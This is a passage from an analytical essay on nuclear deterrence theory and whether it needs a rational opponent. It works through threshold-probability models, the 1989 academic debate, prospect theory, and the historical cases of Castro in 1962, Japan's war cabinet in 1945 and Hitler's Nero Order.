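# Does nuclear deterrence need a rational opponent?

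## What deterrence by retaliation assumes about the opponent

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it against each other during the Cold War, and nine states now have nuclear weapons, according to Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs. The threat works only if the person who could order the attack thinks about what would follow and decides against it. Deterrence therefore depends heavily on whether that person compares his options at all, whether he minds being destroyed, and how badly he wants what an attack might win him. People often combine these requirements by asking whether he is "rational", but an opponent can meet one and fail another.

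### Punishment, denial and the retaliatory force

*Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade* defines deterrence as persuading an adversary that he is better off not acting, either because he would probably fail or because the harm he would suffer would outweigh what he gained. The first is deterrence by denial, such as fortifying a border, and the second is deterrence by punishment, such as aiming a missile at the invader's capital. Conventional forces have traditionally deterred mostly by denial, according to CNA, an American defence research organisation.

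Cimbala (2017) points out in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that nuclear weapons separated the ability to destroy an enemy's country from the ability to defeat its forces. Before 1945 a state usually had to win the fighting before it could do such damage, but a nuclear state that is losing every battle can still destroy its opponent's cities.

A state can retaliate only if enough of its weapons survive the enemy's first strike. A retaliatory force (or second-strike force) consists of weapons that would survive: submarines at sea, bombers already in the air, and missiles in hardened silos or on mobile launchers. Once both sides have such a force, neither can physically protect itself. Each then has to rely on dissuading the other from attacking, as Powell (2003) explains in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*.

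### The opponent the early strategists had in mind

Bernard Brodie, a naval theorist at Yale, began a book on nuclear strategy within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*. The book's best-known essay, *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), argued that an aggressor who had to fear retaliation would find no victory worth suffering it. Brodie wrote that "the prediction is more important than the fact." He thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an aggressor, and so would the aggressor's belief that there was a good chance, even if retaliation wasn't certain.

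Brodie did not assume an especially sane opponent. He blamed the Second World War on irresponsible dictators who believed, along with their general staffs, that aggression would succeed with few losses, and he thought such men might come to rule powerful states again. He hoped to remove the belief that losses would be small, "if not among madmen rulers then at least among their military supporters". He doubted that a totalitarian government would mind losing its cities less than a democracy would, and he expected fear of atomic attack to be high everywhere.

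Over the next fifteen years, theorists came to describe the opponent more abstractly. In *Perfect Deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour (2000) list Herman Kahn, Thomas Schelling, Albert Wohlstetter and Glenn Snyder among those who turned Brodie's idea into what they call classical deterrence theory. Much of the formal theory came from RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US military. Its analysts applied game theory and took "acting rationally" to mean maximising a payoff. Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) analysed deterring an attack and defending against one in a single framework, with criteria for choosing between policies. Kahn distinguished deterring an all-out attack on the United States ("Type I") from using the threat of an American first strike to deter lesser provocations ("Type II"). Schelling studied how a threat that would be ruinous to carry out could still frighten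 an opponent.

Deterrence theorists shared the assumption that an opponent weighs losses against gains, so one can change its behaviour by changing the losses. In the more structural versions of the theory, as Zagare and Kilgour describe them, all states are alike and are assumed to want to attack, so only the losses vary. Some of these theorists concluded that a few more states should have nuclear weapons, but not states whose leaders they considered irrational. Zagare and Kilgour object that this exception contradicts the theory's axioms.

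### The basic choice

Suppose an opponent is deciding whether to attack. If he holds back he has the status quo, meaning what he has now and expects to keep, and this is worth S to him. A successful attack is worth G. His own destruction is worth D. If he attacks, retaliation follows with probability p. Attacking therefore gives him D with probability p and G the rest of the time, which averages out at pD + (1 − p)G. He does better to hold back when

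S > pD + (1 − p)G

which rearranges to

p > (G − S) / (G − D).

The fraction on the right is the threshold probability: the chance of retaliation above which he prefers the status quo to attacking.

S, G and D are utilities, numbers that represent which gambles the opponent would accept, rather than sums of money or numbers of lives. Their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer. Setting D = 0 puts destruction at the bottom of the scale and does not mean that he is indifferent to it. All the numbers, including p, are his own estimates, so the defender's actual arsenal affects his decision only by affecting those estimates.

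| Opponent | S | G | D | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content with what he has, modest prize | 90 | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Has little to lose, same prize | 10 | 100 | 0 | 90% |
| Content, but sees an enormous prize | 90 | 10,000 | 0 | 99.1% |
| Values destruction as highly as the status quo | 90 | 100 | 90 | 100% |

The contented opponent does not attack if he thinks the chance of retaliation is above 10%. This puts numbers on Brodie's claim, which depends on S being close to G. If the opponent has far less to lose and the prize is the same, the defender needs the chance of retaliation to be above 90%. The opponent with the enormous prize has consistent preferences and ranks destruction last, as the others do, but he would still accept a 99% chance of it for a 1% chance of the prize. Even certain retaliation does not deter the opponent who values destruction as highly as the status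 quo. It leaves him indifferent, and any chance he sees of escaping it makes him prefer to attack.

So the opponent has to compare outcomes consistently, since otherwise S, G and D would have no stable values in the formula. He also has to prefer the status quo to destruction. Finally, his aims have to be limited, meaning that fully achieving them would be worth only moderately more to him than what he already has.

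Unlike the other assumptions, limited aims matter only when retaliation is doubtful. If retaliation is certain (p = 1), an attack is worth D, however large G is. Any opponent who prefers the status quo to destruction then holds back, even one who wants to rule the world. D here has to be the value of the whole outcome in which he attacks and is then destroyed, including any satisfaction he would take in having killed his enemies. But very little doubt is needed for the size of the prize to matter. For the opponent with G = 10,000, a 2% chance of escaping retaliation makes the attack worth 200, more than twice the value of the status quo.

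### Why retaliation is doubtful

An attacker always has a reason to doubt that the defender will retaliate. Retaliating does not bring back the cities already lost, and if the attacker has weapons in reserve, it may lead the attacker to destroy whatever is left. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture that RAND later reprinted, Ellsberg (1968) observed that threats in general have this built-in implausibility. He wrote that the threatener can get around it by binding himself irrevocably, putting up something he forfeits if he backs down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or appearing irrational himself.

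Zagare (2023) regards this as a basic contradiction in the classical theory, which treats players as rational when they are being deterred and irrational when they are deterring others. He cites Brodie's later remark, from 1959, that the enemy must expect a vindictive and irrational response. The objection is serious for a theory meant to describe both sides by the same rules. It matters less for the calculation above, which depends on how strongly the opponent expects retaliation, whatever his reason for expecting it.

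Schelling argued that a state that could not believably threaten to commit suicide on purpose could still let a crisis continue, knowing that events might get out of hand. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance" and described it as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes this description and objects that the method really does leave the outcome to chance.

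Powell turns the idea into a model of crises as contests of resolve, and defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it will run to prevail. Resolve rises with the value of prevailing and with how much the state would lose by giving in, and it falls with the harm a nuclear strike would do. Resolve is the threshold fraction again, with giving in replacing the status quo. Because the risks in such a contest are well short of certainty, how much each side values prevailing matters throughout. In Powell's model, if both states know which is more resolute, the less resolute one never starts a crisis, so crises happen only when the states are unsure which is more resolute.

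### When holding back is dangerous too

The formula assumes that an opponent who does not attack will not be attacked. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) drops that assumption. In it, a Soviet leader chooses between Strike and Wait, and if he waits, the Americans may strike first.

If the contented opponent, with S = 90 and G = 100, sees a 20% chance that waiting will end in his destruction, waiting is worth 72 to him instead of 90. The chance of retaliation needed to deter him then rises from 10% to 28%, though his character has not changed. Ellsberg used a different threshold, the critical risk, which is the perceived chance of an American first strike at which Strike and Wait look equally good. If this opponent sees a 50% chance of retaliation, an attack is worth 50 to him, and his critical risk is about 44%.

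Some weapons bought for deterrence could therefore weaken it. Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. They would add little to retaliation, because the Soviet Union could destroy them in a first strike, but they would make an American first strike more damaging and so more tempting. Soviet leaders would then have more reason to expect an American attack and more to fear from waiting instead of striking first. Submarines and hardened missiles, by contrast, made retaliation more certain without adding much to a first strike.

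Ellsberg also warned against assuming that the opponent prefers peace to striking first. He credited Wohlstetter with the point that American retaliation might be so vulnerable that the Russians could expect less destruction from it than they had already suffered in their history, while a future without war could look very bad in abnormal conditions. Chatham House gives a present-day example, in which an isolated leadership, such as North Korea's, might think using nuclear weapons better than losing power. Such a leadership would have a low S without any defect in its reasoning.

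### Misperception, accident and divided governments

Even an opponent with suitable values can get the probabilities wrong. Chatham House notes that people tend to treat unlikely events as impossible. This matters most when a small chance of retaliation should be enough to deter. If an opponent's threshold for holding back is a 10% chance of retaliation and the real chance is 15%, he ought to hold back, but he may treat the 15% as zero.

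Ellsberg had a partial answer to errors of this kind. He accepted that deterrence could fail because American estimates were wrong, because circumstances changed, or because Soviet behaviour was impulsive, badly coordinated or the work of disobedient subordinates. He thought these problems were less likely to be fatal when striking looked much worse than waiting. With S = 90 and G = 100, a 50% chance of retaliation makes an attack worth 50, far below the status quo. A 12% chance makes it worth 88. Both figures are low enough to deter, but at 88 a lost ally or an uprising at home could reverse the decision. Ellsberg also expected leaders to guard more carefully against accidents and hasty decisions when the gap was wide.

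A wide margin does not help much if war can start without anyone deciding to start it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the US Navy dropped depth charges on Soviet submarines without knowing that they carried nuclear weapons. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, concluded that leading officials in that crisis believed nuclear war could come without either side making a cold-blooded decision to start one. Classical theorists had argued that no rational leader would start a war deliberately, so they considered accidental war the gravest remaining danger. This risk exists even with a fully rational opponent, and Schelling's method of making threats believable depends on it.

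The formula also uses a single S, G and D for a government made up of many people. Cimbala cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's finding that military organisations tend to favour striking first when war looks inevitable. In a nuclear crisis, the other side may notice the preparations and strike before they are complete. Brodie had hoped instead that generals who understood the consequences would restrain a ruler who did not. Either can happen, depending on the state and its ruler, so the values to use in the formula depend on who in that government can order an attack and who can block it.

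## What "rational" means in deterrence theory

The threshold formula describes an opponent who ranks outcomes consistently and acts on that ranking. People who argue over whether an adversary is rational usually mean more than that. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, an article about Iran, argues that readers take "rational" to mean intelligent, organised, cautious and even Western. Game theorists mean only that a person has coherent enough preferences to make choices.

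### Two senses of the word

In their chapter *Rationality and deterrence*, Zagare and Kilgour distinguish instrumental from procedural rationality. An instrumentally rational leader has consistent preferences and chooses whatever he expects to serve them best. The definition does not restrict what he may prefer. Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, allows that his goals may be wrong-headed or driven by emotion, and that pursuing them may end in disaster.

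A procedurally rational leader makes decisions by reasoning soundly from accurate information. Zagare describes the ideal case as a leader who is almost omniscient and coolly weighs every possible course of action. This standard is more demanding, but it doesn't require sensible or humane goals either, since a leader can plan a massacre with excellent information and careful staff work.

Suppose a leader values dying in a nuclear war against his enemies at 95 and the status quo at 90. He knows exactly what the enemy's arsenal can do, calmly works through his options and attacks. He is rational in both senses, but the threat of death cannot deter him because he prefers martyrdom to the status quo.

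A leader who is terrified of war might trust rumours, misread his briefings and believe that the defender has ten times as many missiles as it does. He reasons badly, but the threat of retaliation deters him, and it would deter him even if the defender were too weak to retaliate. Errors like his make deterrence easier. Bad reasoning is dangerous to the defender when it leads the opponent to underestimate the chance of retaliation or the damage it would do.

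The political scientist Patrick Morgan observed that deterrence sometimes fails between states that appear rational and sometimes succeeds despite irrationality. He concluded that theorists should stop assuming rationality. In *Deterrence theory*, Quackenbush (2010) replies that Morgan's evidence, such as leaders acting under strong emotion or without enough time or information, counts only against procedural rationality. Deterrence theorists need to assume instrumental rationality, and in Quackenbush's view emotions and cognitive limits can shape a leader's preferences without making the leader irrational.

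### The 1989 exchange

In the 1970s and 1980s, several scholars studied international crises in detail and reported that leaders often had not behaved as deterrence theorists expected. Achen and Snidal (1989) answered them in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, part of a symposium in the journal *World Politics*. In their version of the theory, the leader makes the same comparison as in the threshold formula but also considers how likely he is to win the war.

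Achen and Snidal did not claim that leaders actually calculate expected utility. They borrowed the economist Milton Friedman's argument that a theorist may treat people as if they calculated, provided that they behave accordingly. Friedman's example was an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the equations of motion. Achen and Snidal disagreed about whether leaders' conscious thinking comes close to an expected-utility calculation, but they considered the theory compatible with either answer. To refute it, a critic therefore has to show that a leader chose differently from someone with consistent preferences, not just that the leader panicked or ignored a report.

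They also distrusted what leaders say about their own thinking. A scholar who tests the theory against a leader's stated preferences must assume that the leader reported them accurately. If the test fails, either the theory or that assumption could be false.

Their most damaging objection was that the choice of cases was biased. When a threat works so well that nobody challenges it, there is no crisis for historians to study. A collection of crises will therefore contain many failures of deterrence, whatever the true rate of failure. Scholars also disagreed about which cases were failures. Bruce Russett treated the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, a Taiwanese-held island off the Chinese coast, as a success for deterrence. Alexander George and Richard Smoke treated it as a failure, and Richard Ned Lebow left it out because he did not think the crisis was acute enough.

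In *Rational Deterrence Theory*, published in the same issue, Lebow and Stein (1989) attacked the premises. In their reading, deterrence theorists assume that a would-be attacker is instrumentally rational, takes risks for gain, is not constrained by domestic politics, and can tell whether he is the challenger or the defender. They argued that such leaders are uncommon. In their account, Khrushchev was trying mainly to avoid a loss when he sent missiles to Cuba. So were Japan's leaders in 1941 and Anwar Sadat when he took Egypt to war against Israel in 1973.

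Lebow and Stein also pointed to leaders whose calculations were wildly wrong. In May 1967, shortly before Israel defeated Egypt in six days, the Egyptian war minister Shams al-Din Badran estimated that his forces could cope with the US Sixth Fleet if it intervened for Israel. They asked whether Achen and Snidal would attribute this to mental disorder, which Achen and Snidal had excluded from their theory, or admit that it was a systematic miscalculation of the kind that defeats the theory's predictions. They concluded that rational deterrence theories were about "nonexistent decision makers operating in nonexistent environments".

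Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, took a position between the two in his own contribution. He respected the deductive theory but thought that much depended on leaders' values and beliefs, which the theorists took as given and the case studies helped to explain. Lebow and Stein cite his essay on when deterrence provokes the use of force, which can happen if the opponent reads a threat as preparation for an attack.

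Achen and Snidal were right that nobody can work out from a list of crises how often deterrence fails. But a government in a crisis faces an opponent whom the general fear of war has already failed to stop, so it has good reason to study similar opponents. George and Smoke (1989), in *Deterrence and Foreign Policy*, noted that Achen and Snidal themselves accepted that case studies help build theory. Fearon (2002) later traced much of the dispute to how states choose which crises to enter. A state that challenges a defender over something the defender obviously cares about has usually taken resistance into account already. Deterrent threats made after the challenge therefore tend to fail in the cases where they are relatively most credible.

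The long absence of nuclear war does not prove the theory right. Weiner (2023) describes Benoît Pelopidas's alternative explanation that luck kept accidents and misunderstandings from leading to nuclear use, and that wise or rational choices had little to do with it. However, the theory's critics had no finished replacement. Rhodes (1988), in *Nuclear weapons and credibility*, judged that the best available models based on how leaders process information could not yet predict behaviour, and so could not guide policy.

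### The charge of circularity

If theorists call the attacker irrational whenever a threat fails, no failure can count against deterrence theory. They can also protect the theory by calling everyone rational. Quackenbush writes that all actions are rational "by assumption", because proving otherwise would require showing that a leader deliberately chose against his own preferences in the situation as he saw it. Quackenbush thinks this is immensely difficult, if not impossible. By this assumption, a leader who attacked must have preferred attacking. Lebow and Stein quote Dwain Mefford's complaint that theorists can add an almost unlimited variety of assumptions about a leader's utilities and perceptions to the bare idea of rational choice.

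Zagare concedes that the definition is a tautology, "albeit a most useful one". It lets analysts connect leaders' decisions with their goals while assuming only that leaders act for reasons and not at random. The tautology does little harm if analysts say what a leader wants before they see what he does. Suppose they judge from his past decisions that he would run at most a 20% risk of retaliation to take a province. If he then attacks while believing the risk is 60%, their prediction has failed, and they have to revise their view of his aims or his consistency.

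If this defence lets theorists call an undeterred leader rational as readily as a deterred one, then knowing that an opponent is rational does not help predict whether a threat will stop him from attacking. One also has to know his values and his estimates.

Instrumental rationality still requires consistent preferences. A leader who ranks the same outcomes differently depending on how his advisers describe them fails this requirement, and psychologists have found that ordinary people often choose this way.

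### Leaders who think they are already losing

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists who developed prospect theory, found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have or feel entitled to. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Each additional unit gained or lost also matters less than the one before, so losing 150 feels less than three times as bad as losing 50. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted formulas to 25 graduate students' choices between gambles for money. With their median estimates, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

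Suppose a leader will certainly lose 50 if he does nothing, but can instead take a gamble with a 35% chance of losing 150 and a 65% chance of losing nothing. The gamble's expected loss is 52.5, so a leader who only wanted to minimize expected loss would accept the sure loss. The formula gives the sure loss a value of −70.4 and the gamble a value of −64.7, which is 35% of the −185.0 it assigns to losing 150, so he gambles. He would gamble whenever the chance of losing 150 was below about 38%, while a leader minimizing expected loss would gamble only when it was below about 33%.

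A change of reference point can reverse a decision even if the outcomes stay the same. Suppose a ruler can settle for 50 villages or fight, with a 35% chance of ending up with all 150 and a 65% chance of ending up with none. If he counts villages as gains from zero, settling is worth 31.3 to him and fighting 28.8, so he settles. If he regards all 150 as rightfully his, settling is a loss of 100, worth −129.5, and fighting is a 65% chance of losing 150, worth −120.2, so he fights.

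Leaders who think they are already losing may therefore run risks that they would refuse if they had accepted their position. Lebow and Stein's cases fit this pattern, but they also fit the ordinary formula, in which having less to lose can raise the threshold by far more than the increase from 33% to 38% here. Graduate students choosing between sums of money are also in a very different situation from a government choosing war.

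Nuclear retaliation is often a small chance of an enormous loss. Calculations for such gambles have to include probability weighting, which the examples above leave out. Tversky and Kahneman found that people give small probabilities too much weight. Suppose the leader can accept a sure loss of 50 or a 5% chance of losing 1,000. Without weighting, he gambles, because the gamble is worth −49.1 and the sure loss −70.4. With their 1992 weighting, he treats the 5% chance as about 11%, so the gamble is worth about −109 and he accepts the sure loss. But people sometimes treat unlikely events as impossible, so a leader who thinks retaliation unlikely may be either unusually cautious or unusually bold.

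### Fear without fine calculation

Kenneth Waltz, who thought that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful, believed that deterrence depends on fear and does not require much calculation. In his view, a leader does not have to be clever to see that he could lose everything. Waltz had confused and frightened leaders in mind when he argued that a state will hold back even if it thinks retaliation is merely possible.

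Like Brodie's claim, this one depends on the opponent's values. With G = 100 and D = 0, a 1% chance of retaliation deters only a leader who values the status quo at more than 99. Most governments may well value it that highly most of the time, but that is a claim about what they want.

Zagare and Kilgour doubt that the prospect of heavy losses is enough to keep the peace. They note that Norman Angell made the same argument about modern war in 1910, four years before the First World War. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments in 1914 could still hope for a quick victory with tolerable losses, and nuclear retaliation would leave no such hope. Quackenbush cites evidence that states without nuclear weapons have not been noticeably cautious towards states that have them. The non-nuclear states may have reasonably judged that nobody would use nuclear weapons over a limited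 attack.

Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, objects that analysts who are sure what any sane leader would do are projecting their own values onto him. *Deterrence is Not Rocket Science* (Payne, 2022) lists what they would need to find out, including how the opponent ranks his goals, how much harm he is willing to absorb, how he perceives the deterring state, and how healthy he is. Payne finds few, if any, universal constants. Two rational leaders could respond to the same threat in opposite ways. *Tailoring Deterrence* (Faris, 2025) therefore recommends that the United States fit its threats to each opponent instead of planning against a generic "rational actor".

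Waltz could answer that the wish to survive is one of the few constants. He could add that outsiders know little about what leaders of closed governments privately value, and that a planner who tailors a threat to a mistaken view of a leader may do worse than one who assumes an ordinary fear of death. Payne's objection is strongest for threats well short of annihilation, where culture, pride and domestic politics can affect the leader's decision more.

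### Revenge, anger and brinkmanship

Amadae (2015) concludes in *Deterrence* that retaliating after deterrence has failed violates instrumental rationality. This holds only if the retaliator does not want revenge.

Experiments suggest that many people want revenge and will pay for it. In a 2004 study, Dominique de Quervain and colleagues scanned the brains of men whose partners in a money game had betrayed their trust. Men who showed more activity in a region associated with reward gave up more of their own money to punish the partner. Anger also changes how people see risk. About two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues had nearly a thousand Americans dwell on either what angered them about the attacks or what frightened them. The angry group then gave lower estimates of future risks than the frightened group.

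Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino came closer to nuclear decisions in a 2017 survey experiment. They described an imaginary war that began with an Iranian attack on an American ship, and asked Americans about dropping a nuclear weapon on an Iranian city to save 20,000 US soldiers. Roughly 60% approved, even in the version where the bomb would kill two million civilians. But Iran could not strike back with nuclear weapons in that scenario, and none of these experiments put anyone in the place of a leader who expected to lose his own cities.

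In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott apply psychological research of this kind to crises between nuclear powers, without running an experiment themselves. They start from Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance." Other theorists had assumed that such a threat is believable only if events can escape the leaders' control.

Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders still make choices in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and there were several false warnings of missile attack. For any of these incidents to lead to nuclear war, a leader would still have had to decide to respond with nuclear weapons. Much of the danger was that he might overreact to an accident, lose control of himself after a humiliation, or mistake a disobedient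 officer's act for a deliberate attack. An opponent who cannot predict those reactions has reason to be careful, even if he is sure that neither side wants war.

This makes a defender's threat easier to believe without anyone having to arrange an irreversible commitment. But the attacker has emotions too. Rage may make him see less risk in attacking and value hurting his enemy enough to accept terrible losses. The economist Alexander Field concluded from the Cold War that deterrence works because people are not entirely rational. Zagare answers in *Explaining the Long Peace* that Field defined rationality too rigidly. Under the instrumental definition, a stable desire for revenge is one more preference. A burst of rage that a leader would disown an hour later is harder to fit into that definition, because his preferences before, during and after it conflict.

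### Do states usually decide rationally?

John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in *How States Think* (2023) that states usually act rationally. They call a decision rational if policymakers base it on a credible theory of how international politics works and reach it through genuine deliberation. This definition is closer to procedural than to instrumental rationality, though it does not require accurate information. They reject the "as if" approach because it leaves out how leaders think, and expected-utility calculation as a standard because leaders seldom know the relevant probabilities.

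Most of the decisions they examine count as rational by their test, including Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the American settlement of the Cuban missile crisis. They classify a few as non-rational, such as the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

One objection is that the test is too easy to pass, because international relations scholars have produced so many respectable theories that a government can find one to support almost any policy. Another is that chosen cases cannot establish what most states do, a complaint Achen and Snidal made against their own critics. Psychologists would add that advisers who deliberate together can reinforce a shared mistake. Mearsheimer and Rosato think debate generally corrects individuals' biases, but it can do so only where advisers dare to disagree with the ruler.

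Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right about how often states are rational, that is only limited comfort to a defender. Japan's leaders deliberated at length in 1941 and then attacked a country they knew to be much stronger. Mearsheimer and Rosato also hold that a rational state must rank survival above its other goals, and that states almost always do. Neither instrumental nor procedural rationality requires that ranking, and the leader who prefers martyrdom is rational in both senses.

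## Valuing survival and having limited aims

Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that rational states put their own survival first. But the person who orders an attack may also want to stay alive, keep his regime in power, preserve his nation or see his cause win. Some leaders have been ready to give up one of these aims for another. The four are easy to treat as one because a nuclear war could make them all impossible.

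### Whose survival counts

A threat to destroy cities may not frighten a leader who cares mainly about his own life and has a deep bunker. If he expects his rivals to kill him for backing down, he may run a risk that most of his citizens would refuse. The political scientist Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that some leaders keep fighting wars they are losing because even a moderate defeat would lead to their imprisonment, exile or death, and fighting on gives them a small chance of avoiding that punishment. Peace has a low S for such a leader, although S may be high for his country.

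A leader's willingness to die is poor evidence that he would sacrifice his nation. Soldiers risk their lives so that their countries will survive, and a head of government can have the same motive.

The cause is the hardest of the four to threaten, because a leader may expect it to outlive him, his government and his country. Suppose a leader puts the status quo at 90 and a successful attack at 100. He values his country's destruction at 0 if the cause dies with it, and at 80 if the cause goes on to win. If he thinks the cause has a 75% chance of winning after the war, destruction is worth 60 to him, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter him rises from 10% to 25%. Another leader might value victory after his country's destruction at 95 and feel 95% sure of it. Destruction is then worth slightly more to him than the status quo, so even certain retaliation does not deter him. Neither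 leader has to want death, and the belief does not have to be religious. A Marxist who thinks history guarantees the victory of communism could reason in the same way.

### Castro in October 1962

Fidel Castro, the leader of Cuba, seemed ready to let his country be destroyed for a cause of this kind. On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy revealed that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Four days later Castro expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours. In *Fidel Castro's Letter* to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, he wrote that the attack would most likely be an air strike on particular targets and was less likely to be a full invasion. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let the United States launch a nuclear strike against it first. He wrote that such an invasion would be "the moment to eliminate this danger forever".

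Khrushchev read this as a call for an immediate pre-emptive strike, and he repeated that reading in memoirs quoted in dwkcommentaries' *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. Deseret News' *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S* (1990) reported that Castro released the letter that year to show that he had meant a strike only after an invasion. The letter does include that condition. So does the Russian archive's copy, translated as *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), in which he speaks more mildly of "considering the elimination of such a danger".

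The Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, was with Castro as he composed the letter. Alekseev (1962), in *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee*, reported that Castro stayed until seven in the morning, dictating and redictating the text dozens of times. Alekseev could not follow the intricate phrasing and asked whether Castro was proposing a nuclear first strike. Castro said he did not want to put it so directly, but that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviets should not wait for their treachery and should "erase them from the face of the earth". He put the chance of no attack at 5%.

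It is less clear that Castro placed little value on Cuba's survival. dwkcommentaries quotes him recalling, at a 1992 conference in Havana, that he had been certain an invasion would lead to nuclear war and that everyone in Cuba had been resigned to disappearing. If he believed this in 1962, he thought an invasion would leave nothing of Cuba to save, whether the Americans or the Soviets struck first. The order would not have mattered to someone who cared only about Cuba, but someone who also cared about the socialist bloc would have wanted the Soviets to strike first. A leader with an ordinary attachment to his country could therefore have written the same letter.

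Castro's reaction to the settlement is stronger evidence. He was furious when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. On 31 October he wrote to Khrushchev that the Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them, and that this had not led them to ask him to withdraw the missiles or to yield. According to History News Network, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, asked Castro in 1992 whether he would have recommended using the nuclear weapons on the island and what would then have happened to Cuba. In the 2003 film *The Fog of War*, McNamara recalled Castro answering that he had recommended it, and that Cuba would have been totally destroyed.

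But Castro also had terms for a settlement. In *Castro Addresses Conference* (1992), a transcript of his speech at the Havana meeting, he said he would have accepted a withdrawal on honourable conditions if Khrushchev had consulted him. His demands in 1962 included an end to the American economic blockade and the return of the naval base at Guantánamo. By 1992 he had reason to present himself as more flexible than he had been. Yet he wrote to Khrushchev on 28 October 1962 that Cuban gunners would hold their fire while negotiations lasted (*Cuban Missile Crisis*, Khrushchev and Castro, 1962).

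Some of Castro's apparent indifference to destruction was confidence in his ally's strength. He recalled assuming that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did, and said he would have advised prudence had he known that it had only about 50 or 60.

Khrushchev shared Castro's cause but rejected his proposal. "We struggle against imperialism, not in order to die," he replied on 30 October, adding that the aim was to lose as little as possible and win more later. Castro's preferences were more dangerous, but he did not control the missiles. Their preferences may have differed partly because communism could outlive Cuba much more easily than it could outlive the Soviet Union. The leader of a small ally can see its destruction as a sacrifice for a larger movement that will continue, which the leader of the movement's main state has less reason to expect.

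Castro never took a settled position on the letter. In 2010 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that, knowing what he now knew, "it wasn't worth it all". Within days he complained that Goldberg had missed the irony (Tamayo, 2010, *Comments were misinterpreted, Fidel Castro says*).

### Japan's war cabinet in August 1945

The six members of Japan's Supreme War Council met on 9 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima and hours after Soviet armies had entered Manchuria, to discuss the Allied demand for surrender. During the meeting they learned that a second bomb had hit Nagasaki. All six insisted on preserving the imperial house. The prime minister, the foreign minister and the navy minister were willing to surrender on that condition alone. General Anami Korechika, the war minister, and the two chiefs of staff also insisted that Japan disarm its own troops and try its own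 war criminals, and that the Allies occupy the country as little as possible or not at all.

That night they argued the question before Emperor Hirohito. Hoshina Zenshirō, a naval official who took notes, recorded Anami as saying that Japan should keep faith with its cause even if its hundred million people had to die side by side. This goes further than anything in Castro's letter, because Anami could have ended the war by agreeing to the Allies' terms, whereas Castro thought the enemy was about to leave him no choice.

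Anami also had a military argument. He and the chiefs of staff expected an American invasion and thought they could inflict heavy enough losses for Washington to offer better terms. Hirohito sided with the foreign minister and, after a further exchange with the Allies, ordered surrender on 14 August. In his broadcast announcement, he gave the "obliteration of the Japanese nation" as one consequence of fighting on. Anami signed the surrender decision, gave no support to the officers who attempted a coup that night, and killed himself the next morning. Some of his colleagues later maintained that he had talked of fighting on mainly to keep the army from revolting, but his death makes that hard to check.

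Anami was ready to die and, if Hoshina's notes are accurate, to let the nation die. He still ranked obedience to the emperor above fighting on. A foreign analyst relying only on Anami's speeches would probably have predicted that he would join the coup.

Historians disagree about how much the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack each influenced Hirohito. The case is also an imperfect test of deterrence, because the Allies were trying to make Japan stop fighting and accept defeat and occupation. Deterrence requires only that the opponent leave things as they are, which is usually easier to accept.

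### Hitler's demolition order

On 19 March 1945, with the Allies advancing into Germany from east and west, Adolf Hitler issued what became known as the Nero Order, to destroy the transport, industrial and supply installations that they might capture. Lex Anteinternet's *Monday, March 19, 1945. The Nero Decree* (2025) reproduces his military justification, that it was a mistake to expect Germany to use undamaged installations again after recapturing lost territory. Armies in retreat have often burned what they left behind, and a leader who still hoped to win could have issued such an order.

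Hitler's conversation with Albert Speer, his armaments minister, is harder to explain in that way. He told Speer that the needs of German civilians were unimportant because the "best Germans" had already died, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler's "Nero Order"*. Speer is the source for much of what Hitler said privately on the subject, and after the war he had good reason to emphasise the contrast between them. But he had already repeated remarks of this kind to Hitler in a letter of 29 March 1945, asking him to lift the order (*Hitlers „Verbrannte Erde“ Befehl (Nero-Befehl)*, Hitler and Speer, 1945).

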